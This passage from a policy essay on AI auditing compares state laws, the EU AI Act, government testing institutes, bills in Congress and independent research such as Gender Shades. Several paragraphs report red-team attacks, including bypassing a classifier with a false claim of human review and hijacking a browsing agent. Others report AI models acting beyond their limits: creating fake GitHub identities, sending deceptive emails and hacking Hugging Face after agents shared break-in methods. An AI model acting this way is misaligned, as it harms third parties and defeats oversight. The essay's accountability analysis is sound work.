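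Illinois therefore creates demand for audits, and California creates some supervision of auditors. A state that did both would come fairly close to the plan of Brundage and colleagues. But the Illinois audits begin a year before California's register has to exist, and the register is for audits under California's laws. California may change its rules again, since another proposal, the Assure Act, followed in December 2026.

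### Virginia studies the idea

Virginia began with a bolder plan. Its original bill would have had a state agency license verification organisations, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, urged legislators to reject HB 797 as a "broad, mandatory" regime "without clear evidence" that it would protect consumers better.

The law that passed only directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The study must cover what other states do and what the scheme would cost. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes verification organisations, welcomed the law and reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. Those margins show support for a study, but it is hard to infer much from them about support for licensing.

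The trade group had a fair point about the lack of evidence, since no state had yet run a scheme of this kind. But a study can't supply much of that evidence. Most of it has to come from trying the scheme, perhaps on a small scale, and recording whether the auditors find faults that the companies missed.

### Europe mostly lets companies check themselves

The EU has used supervised private auditors for decades in its product laws, which cover goods from lifts to pacemakers. Before selling a product, the maker has to show through a conformity assessment that the product meets the legal requirements. The maker can do this assessment itself for some products, but for others it has to hire a notified body, usually a private firm. National authorities approve these bodies, check that they are competent and independent of the makers, and can withdraw their approval.

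The AI Act applies this system to high-risk AI but makes limited use of outside bodies. The program that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, yet its developer would assess it without a notified body. The same is true of most other stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education or to judge creditworthiness. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, whose makers need a notified body unless they fully apply official European technical standards. AI that forms part of a product such as a medical device generally needs an outside check if the law on that product already requires one.

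The certificates last at most four years for the stand-alone systems and five for the regulated products, though makers can renew them. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The notified body also periodically audits the maker's quality management. As written, these rules address outdated findings better than any of the American laws.

The system has hardly started. The EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, a European employer that wants an outside check of a hiring program has to arrange one itself.

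Separate rules in the Act require makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe, large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they are doing so. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests.

The code lets a company skip outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the code's risk assessment. The second is when the company looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow. Accreditation would make it harder to claim, because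 a regulator could check the list of accredited evaluators and ask which of them the company had approached.

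## The case for government examiners

A regulator that can check which evaluators a company approached could also examine the model itself. People who favour government examiners think it should, because a public authority has powers that a private auditor lacks. It can make a company hand over a model and its records under threat of a penalty, clear its testers to use classified research on weapons, and stop a release. It also loses no income by reporting bad news, because the company isn't its client.

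"No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a congresswoman from California, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit in Washington, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking senators to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits (ARI, 2026). But setting the standards is a separate job from doing the testing, and two of the three main bills in Congress would leave the testing to private firms.

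Two governments have been testing frontier models for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies picked.

### What government testers have found

Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since changed its name again. Neither can order a company to submit a model, so both depend on agreements with developers.

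In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. The centre's staff had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. The flaws at first looked useless because OpenAI's other defences blocked them, but the staff then combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI agent. About half the time, this let them control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute, which was testing safeguards against biological misuse, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

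Anthropic published a similar account that month. Both institutes had attacked its classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers got past an early version by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the exchange. Anthropic patched that flaw. Another attack disguised harmful requests so well that the company redesigned its safeguards.

The companies wrote both accounts, and they had little reason to publicise faults they had decided not to fix. Even so, the faults they did report were specific, the developers' own staff had missed them, and fixing them protected users. Both exercises were evaluations, not audits, because neither ended in a verdict.

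Government testing can do harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in July 2026 two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while the British institute was testing their hacking skills. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. Private evaluators can also have this problem. One of them, Irregular, misconfigured a test of a Meta model, with a similar result.

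### Washington's voluntary reviews

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made more limited arrangements under the Biden administration. The centre would assess risks to national security, including cyberattacks, but officials were not blocking releases.

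In June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Office of Rep. Lieu, which is promoting a bill to require an off switch for AI systems, says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

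This is the clearest recent case of a government doing what no private auditor could have done, but using export law was a poor way to do it. Congress wrote that law to control what leaves the country, so a developer could not have learned from it beforehand what requirements a model had to meet.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 promised a more regular process, giving officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. On 4 August the White House went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and it decided not to publish the result.

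Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, although one person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, where even the developer's staff have limited access to it. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

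The timing of the review may be a bigger weakness than its secrecy. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 began long before launch. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its researchers traced the breach to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving one another notes and then sharing ways to break in. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

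### California checks what companies disclose

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves most of the testing to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, since they hold much of the expertise, and then having public bodies check their claims.

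The law took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the federal review mostly does not cover. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

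SB 53 does more to set up trust in companies than to verify their claims, because it doesn't give the state the power to test a model or hold back a release. An official who doubts a company's biology results can compare them with its framework, incident reports and what employees say, but can't order a new test. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. They defend the law mainly as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might be wrong. That is reasonable if legislators get the evidence before harm occurs.

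### Europe can demand the model

The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, and if those don't show whether the provider is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a severe, large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The provider may have to give the Commission access to the model's source code as well as its ordinary interface.

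If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can therefore compel access and take a model off the market, two of the powers that supporters want most. But it doesn't approve models before release, so a model it examines may already have millions of users.

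### Three proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further than the voluntary framework. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows Hashim and colleagues, with two details from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
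| When | Every year, in the July version | Before release | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Conditions for federal approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary could suspend development or deployment, in the July version | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary could block a release and issue emergency orders |
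| Status on 4 December 2026 | In the House; revised since July | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The original bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defined a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals, so Illinois could keep its yearly audits. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

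The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would put government employees in charge of testing. They would test each model before the company used it internally, earlier than the voluntary framework's review. The bill would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and a separate rule would hold developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. The bill's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months.

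None of the three is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The companies are also trying to shape the outcome. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill would make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

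### Whether governments have the people

Despite critics' doubts, the record of the two institutes is fairly good evidence that a government can hire enough experts to examine frontier models. Their testers found faults that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed, and the British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead research.

There are also few companies to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, with so few, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a private industry that hardly exists yet. If each of the five submitted six models a year for a full 30-day review, the government would have two or three models under review at any one time, which would require a skilled staff but not a huge one.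 The Institute adds that a rule requiring tests before release would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to run them.

Keeping the experts is harder. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Even a government office with good staff would have trouble designing tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very difficult to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know.

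Ordinary decision systems are also much harder for government examiners to cover because there are so many of them. Thousands of employers use programs that rank job applicants, and no inspectorate could test each one before use. Britain's data protection regulator instead audited a selection of recruitment tools. Checking a sample seems to be the most a government could do in such a field.

### Speed and secrecy

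Governments pass laws slowly, but their testers and officials have sometimes moved quickly. Export controls took two models off the market in the same month that Anthropic launched Fable 5. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. The delay comes later, before a bill gets a vote and before an agency's new powers take effect. Emergency powers that start immediately, as in the SAFE AI Act, would shorten part of that delay.

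Secrecy is a more serious problem because it weakens the case for having a public examiner at all. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected that rules for such important technology can't be both secret and voluntary. In September, groups including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right signed a letter asking the president to publish the framework. ARI (2026) and the other signatories warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

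Defenders of the government can fairly reply that some details must stay secret. A published test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would reveal what a weapon maker needs to know, and a developer could train its model to pass. The signatories accept this and ask only for the standards, requirements, structure and operation of the process. Nobody outside the government has explained why the definition of a covered model, for example, should be secret. The British institute set a better precedent when it disclosed the 19 unauthorised actions during its own tests, because the disclosure embarrassed the institute but still gave other testers something to learn from.

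Industry groups object to how much the examiner would learn. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said the audits and data-sharing rules in the draft behind the FRONTIER Act could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Any examiner with deep access creates that risk, but a private auditor that also serves a company's rivals may create more.

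### Political pressure and concentrated power

A public examiner has no paying client, but it still answers to the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked staff of the American centre to report informally to one of its offices. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The report doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but an examiner who answers privately to politicians could come under pressure to change one.

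The government also has its own interests in the companies. By May 2026 the Pentagon had signed agreements to use AI from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others in classified systems. It was also in court with Anthropic, which had resisted demands to loosen its limits on military use. A month later another part of the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Officials had grounds for concern about the models' hacking abilities. There is no public evidence that the lawsuits influenced them, but without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to check.

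Priorities can also change with the administration. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government, worried about overregulation, went from being interested in AI safety to actively opposing state rules on frontier models. By the summer of 2026, the federal government was reviewing models itself.

Supporters of government examiners sensibly propose protecting the examiner by law. Congress could give the agency's head a fixed term, require published reasons for blocking a model, and let the developer appeal to a court. Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". These measures would not completely protect an agency from a determined president, but informal instructions would at least break an enforceable rule.

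A government that can stop a release can also favour one company over another. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the White House's arrangements a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Open licensing would carry some of the same danger, since a large company can pay for lawyers and withstand delays more easily than a small one. The July FRONTIER Act was meant to limit this danger by covering only companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, which the Office of Rep. Obernolte presents as a way to spare smaller innovators the red tape.

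When several governments examine a model, one can find weaknesses that another misses. In 2025, for example, the British and American institutes both attacked Anthropic's safeguards. A company that thinks the U.S. government has treated its model unfairly could also point to British or EU results, though it would still need U.S. permission to sell the model in the United States.

### Deciding who should build which test

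Governments can do some of the testing and leave the rest to others. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from a group centred on Oxford, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose a way to divide up one part of the work, developing the tests. A government institute could build a test alone, build it with contractors, or pay outsiders to build it independently. The AI company could also build it.

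Their method has two steps. The first is to ask who can build the test, given its cost and the expertise, model access, and any classified information it requires. The second is to choose among those candidates. Speed matters if the harm could come soon, and independence matters more as the possible harm grows. If the best-qualified candidate has a conflict of interest, as an AI company does, the government should consider whether it could detect a faulty test and how long that would take.

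The memo applies this to three cases:

| What the test measures | Main considerations | Who should build it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using deep access to the model | Classified information, rare skills, very large possible harm | Government institutes |
| Whether a model helps people misuse biology with information that isn't secret | Rare skills and large possible harm, but no need for classified information or special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly the companies |
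| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, using queries alone | Expertise in and out of government, little need for classified information | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly the companies |

In the last two cases, others should be able to verify any test that a company builds. A second team could do this simply by repeating the test and comparing the results.

The method is useful because it limits the claim for government examiners to the cases where their advantages matter. It also gives governments a reason to pay for outside work even where they could do everything themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that an institute could lose its budget and become a single point of failure. They admit that some inputs, including the size of particular risks, are uncertain, so two officials could apply the criteria to the same test and disagree. The memo covers only who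 builds a test. An institute could write a biology test and let an accredited auditor run it, or run a test that an outside group had written, although whoever interprets the results needs to know a lot about how the test was made.

The hiring program differs from all three cases. Testing it requires no classified information, and a competent statistician can calculate selection rates and have a colleague check them. The difficult part is obtaining the employer's records when the employer does not want to share them. A regulator with the power to demand those records could let almost anyone do the calculation.

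## The case for scrutiny that companies do not commission

Researchers who can't get an employer's records can sometimes test its hiring from the outside. In the hiring example, they could send the retailer pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's name, then count how many of each get an interview. Social scientists have tested employers and landlords this way for decades. The retailer doesn't have to agree to the test and doesn't choose what is tested.

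Supporters of scrutiny that companies do not commission care most about the freedom to choose the question. A commissioned auditor mostly answers questions that a company, customer or regulator has already asked. If the contract for auditing a hiring program covers only men's and women's selection rates, the auditor may never learn that the program marks down people who took a year off with an illness. The rejected applicants might notice, and so might a journalist who hears from enough of them.

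In 2019 researchers from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and Upturn, a nonprofit, found that Facebook's software could skew the audience for a job advert by sex even when the advertiser had excluded nobody. They bought job adverts on Facebook and requested the same audience each time, leaving the software to decide who in that audience saw each one. The people who saw adverts for lumber jobs were about 90% male, while those who saw adverts for supermarket cashiers were about 85% female. Few people had been looking for this harm, and most critics had concentrated on advertisers who deliberately excluded people.

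In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to change how it delivered housing adverts and to have an outside reviewer check the changes. Federal officials had been investigating before the study appeared, so the researchers don't deserve all the credit. One of the researchers, Miranda Bogen, later led Meta's responsible AI strategy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT).

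### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++.

The test sets researchers normally used could easily hide poor performance on darker-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in one set released by the US government. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through the three products, with no more access than an ordinary customer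 had.

The table gives the percentage of faces that each product got wrong. The last column comes from a repeat test in August 2018, which added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
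| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |

A company that looked only at overall accuracy could have missed all this. Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time in 2017, but roughly 56 of its approximately 80 mistakes were on darker-skinned women, who appeared in about a fifth of the photographs.

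Poor photo quality probably does not explain the gap, although the pictures from the African parliaments varied more in quality. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African pictures, which were sharp and consistent and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter women in this set, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker women. The photographs were posed portraits, so the products might well have done worse on ordinary snapshots.

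### What the named companies did next

The researchers sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three released new versions within seven months of the audit. IBM took 66 days, and the others took about 190. The error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

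Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did about as badly on darker-skinned women in 2018 as the named companies had the year before. This suggests that public naming helped, but it doesn't prove it. There are only five companies, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies might also have fixed their products even without being named.

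Two details strengthen the case for naming companies. The researchers had not shared their set of photographs with any company, so the companies could not have tuned their software to it. Kairos had also publicly discussed the first audit before the repeat test, yet its error rate on darker-skinned women was still 22.5%, so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to fix it.

The improvement was real, but it addressed only what the audit had measured. People who objected to the police using face recognition at all had little reason to be satisfied with software that made fewer mistakes.

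### A more recent audit

Journalists now do similar work on chatbots. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC report that 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Their journalists judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously wrong or missing in 31%, and 20% had major factual errors. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

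The broadcasters have a stake in the results, because chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. They also tested free consumer products in mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the underlying models, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. But journalists working in 14 languages can find errors that a company's testers in California would probably miss, and they need no special access to check whether a chatbot has misquoted a news story.

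### Bans, lawsuits and reports that go nowhere

Outsiders who examine a company's system usually need an account that the company can close. Midjourney, an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he posted evidence that it could produce near copies of scenes from films. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official replied that the agreement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

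Companies can also sue outside researchers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical research about the platform. A judge dismissed the case after eight months, but a smaller group might not have been able to pay its lawyers for that long.

American law protects some of this work. In 2020 a federal court ruled that researchers who planned to test job sites with fake profiles would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms of use. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council made this point at a 2024 workshop, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He wants the law to explicitly cover tests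 for discrimination and harmful output.

Outsiders who find a fault in an AI model may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the same workshop that software testers have established rules for reporting a security hole, but that his own process for AI models was improvised. A fault in a model that other companies build on affects them as well as its developer, and nobody had decided whom to tell first.

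### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a research safe harbour to protect good-faith testers of AI systems from bans and lawsuits. A company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules and not to close their accounts.

The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon types the same things as someone who wants the weapon. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance. Alternatively, a company could ban users first and then offer a fair appeal. Vouching probably works better for researchers with an employer, but it does little for a film artist or a rejected job applicant, who would need the appeal.

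A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other firms, which is one reason to put the protection into law. Consumer Reports (2023) asked American policymakers to explicitly empower public-interest researchers and to require independent third-party testing. The EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for the largest online platforms by letting vetted researchers request internal data to study certain risks. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right.

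*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting faults. Researchers would fill in a standard form, companies would run programmes to receive the reports, and a coordination centre would pass each one to everyone affected. Suppose a researcher finds that the hiring program gives lower scores to CVs that mention wheelchair basketball. The researcher can't see whether the cause is the language model, the developer's instructions or the retailer's settings. The centre would tell all three companies, as well as other vendors that rent the same model.

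People disagree about what counts as unfair, so some reports would be disputed in a way that security reports usually aren't. To settle these disputes, a framework that Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented at the Stanford workshop includes an adjudication process. It also includes fuller published descriptions of each model, which adjudicators could judge reports against, and a scope that widens as people find new uses for a system.

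Companies can also offer "bug bounties", which are payments to people who report faults. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which Buolamwini founded, has studied how these might work for harms like discrimination. Twitter tried one in 2021. Users had noticed that its software for cropping photographs seemed to prefer white faces, and Twitter's own tests found a modest bias. The company cut back on automatic cropping and offered prizes for finding other faults. The winner showed that the software also favoured faces that looked young and slim.

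### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look trustworthy. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced in January 2021 that an outside audit had found its assessments fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and disagreed. He wrote that it covered one specific use and left out the features that had drawn the most criticism, including the analysis of applicants' faces. The audit may have been sound, but HireVue claimed more than the audit supported.

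Laws can encourage the same thing. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which Bogen wrote with two colleagues in September 2026, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people, and might overlook the ways AI does the most damage. Their example is New York City's law on hiring audits, which they think was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law requires figures for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability.

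A related CDT paper, cited by Broadband Breakfast, found that the industry's recent proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A company could pass a thorough audit of its model's biological knowledge while employers used the same model to reject disabled applicants. Bogen also wants audits to have consequences, and says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

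In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories about evaluators whom companies invite in. The signatories say that a frontier company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their methods, their findings and how much access they had. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree, which should make it harder for the company to deflect scrutiny with one favourable report.

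In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sharply criticizes the Forum's more detailed rules on independence. He says they do not cover recent employment at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers, and that they let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in the industry. He imagines a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, sets up an evaluation body with their father's money, and then evaluates her company while she offers him a well-paid job.

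The gaps about jobs and donors look easy to close with stricter disclosure. His best point is that evaluators who hope to be invited again have a reason to be gentle, and disclosure can't fix that. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad 2026) raises a similar doubt, asking whether Anthropic's approach to allowing such evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. It would help to let someone other than the company choose the evaluator, and to protect people who evaluate systems without an invitation.

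### Turning assurance into a profession

Some people hope that examinations and codes of conduct like those for doctors and lawyers would make careless AI audits rarer. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts about this idea for *Going pro?*, a paper for CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The interviewees knew about auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification.

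The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should test claims about an AI system's performance and risk, and examine the organisations behind it. They agreed that practitioners need technical and legal knowledge, and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each practitioners need and how to apply it.

Some of them wanted standards so that everyone would have the same idea of what an audit covers. Others said that in practice standards often restrict both the audit process and its results. This objection supports the case for outside scrutiny, since an auditor who works through a fixed list has less reason to look for anything else.

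Most of them favoured certification, though they didn't expect it to solve everything and disagreed about who should award it. They expected regulation and market pressure to contribute most to creating the profession. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, so that someone who audits banks need not have the same training as someone who audits social media. They also recommend building a strong ethical culture and explaining to clients how assurance helps their business as well as accountability.

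Fifteen interviews can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. Most of the interviewees also work in or around the trade, and people harmed by AI systems might have different priorities. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), an earlier study by AJL researchers, recommended involving those people directly in audits. Selling assurance as good for business makes sense where no law requires it, but a client who buys an audit for that reason probably won't ask the auditor to raise the most awkward questions.

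An auditing profession could also put outsiders at a disadvantage if regulators or courts came to ignore anyone without a certificate. Buolamwini, for example, was a graduate student when she began this work. The simplest safeguard would be to require certification only for people who sell audits, and leave everyone free to test and publish without it.

### What outsiders can't see and don't owe

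Companies reasonably object that outsiders see only the public product. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that three products failed on darker-skinned women but could not say why, because none of the companies had described its training data. Outsiders can't test models before release or models used only internally, and there are limits to what anyone can learn by querying a model. They can also test the wrong thing. Amazon complained in 2019 that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of its software, and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face.

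Amazon was right that the tasks differ, though customers were paying for both. Because the work was published, Amazon's complaint about the version could be checked and answered in public. A commissioned auditor with deeper access might have found the cause of the errors, but might also have signed a contract that kept the errors secret.

Outsiders also owe the company no duty of fairness or confidentiality. A campaign group may choose the test most likely to embarrass the company, and a careless researcher may publish a way to defeat a safeguard before anyone has fixed the weakness. The risk of a biased test is tolerable if the group publishes its method, since others can repeat the test and criticise it. Premature publication is more serious, especially where it could help someone make a weapon.

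Careful outside researchers already accept some duties. The Gender Shades researchers gave the companies more than seven weeks' notice before naming them, and presented IBM's improved results alongside their own. A safe harbour could require such conduct in return for protection, which would give researchers a reason to report dangerous faults privately before publishing them.

Patchy coverage is harder to fix. Academics and journalists study what interests them and what someone will fund, and they favour products that anyone can buy over a tool that one retailer uses internally. They also don't have to repeat an audit a year later, as Raji and Buolamwini did. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would provide accreditation and funding, which could pay for some repeat audits. Commissioned auditors could also adopt tests that outsiders invent. Once a journalist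 had shown that the hiring program marked down people who had been ill, the retailer's auditor could check for it every year.

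## Whether auditors paid by the company report honestly and change its conduct

The retailer's auditor might hesitate to add such a test, because the retailer can hire someone else next year. In most audit markets, the company being audited picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. An auditor may lose that client and deter others by reporting bad news, and may attract clients by gaining a reputation for leniency.

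Payment by the company can distort an audit without anyone lying. An auditor can agree to a narrower scope, take fewer samples, or accept an explanation it should have checked. But an auditor caught misleading people can lose its licence and its reputation. It is hard to tell from theory alone which pressure is stronger, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

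Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

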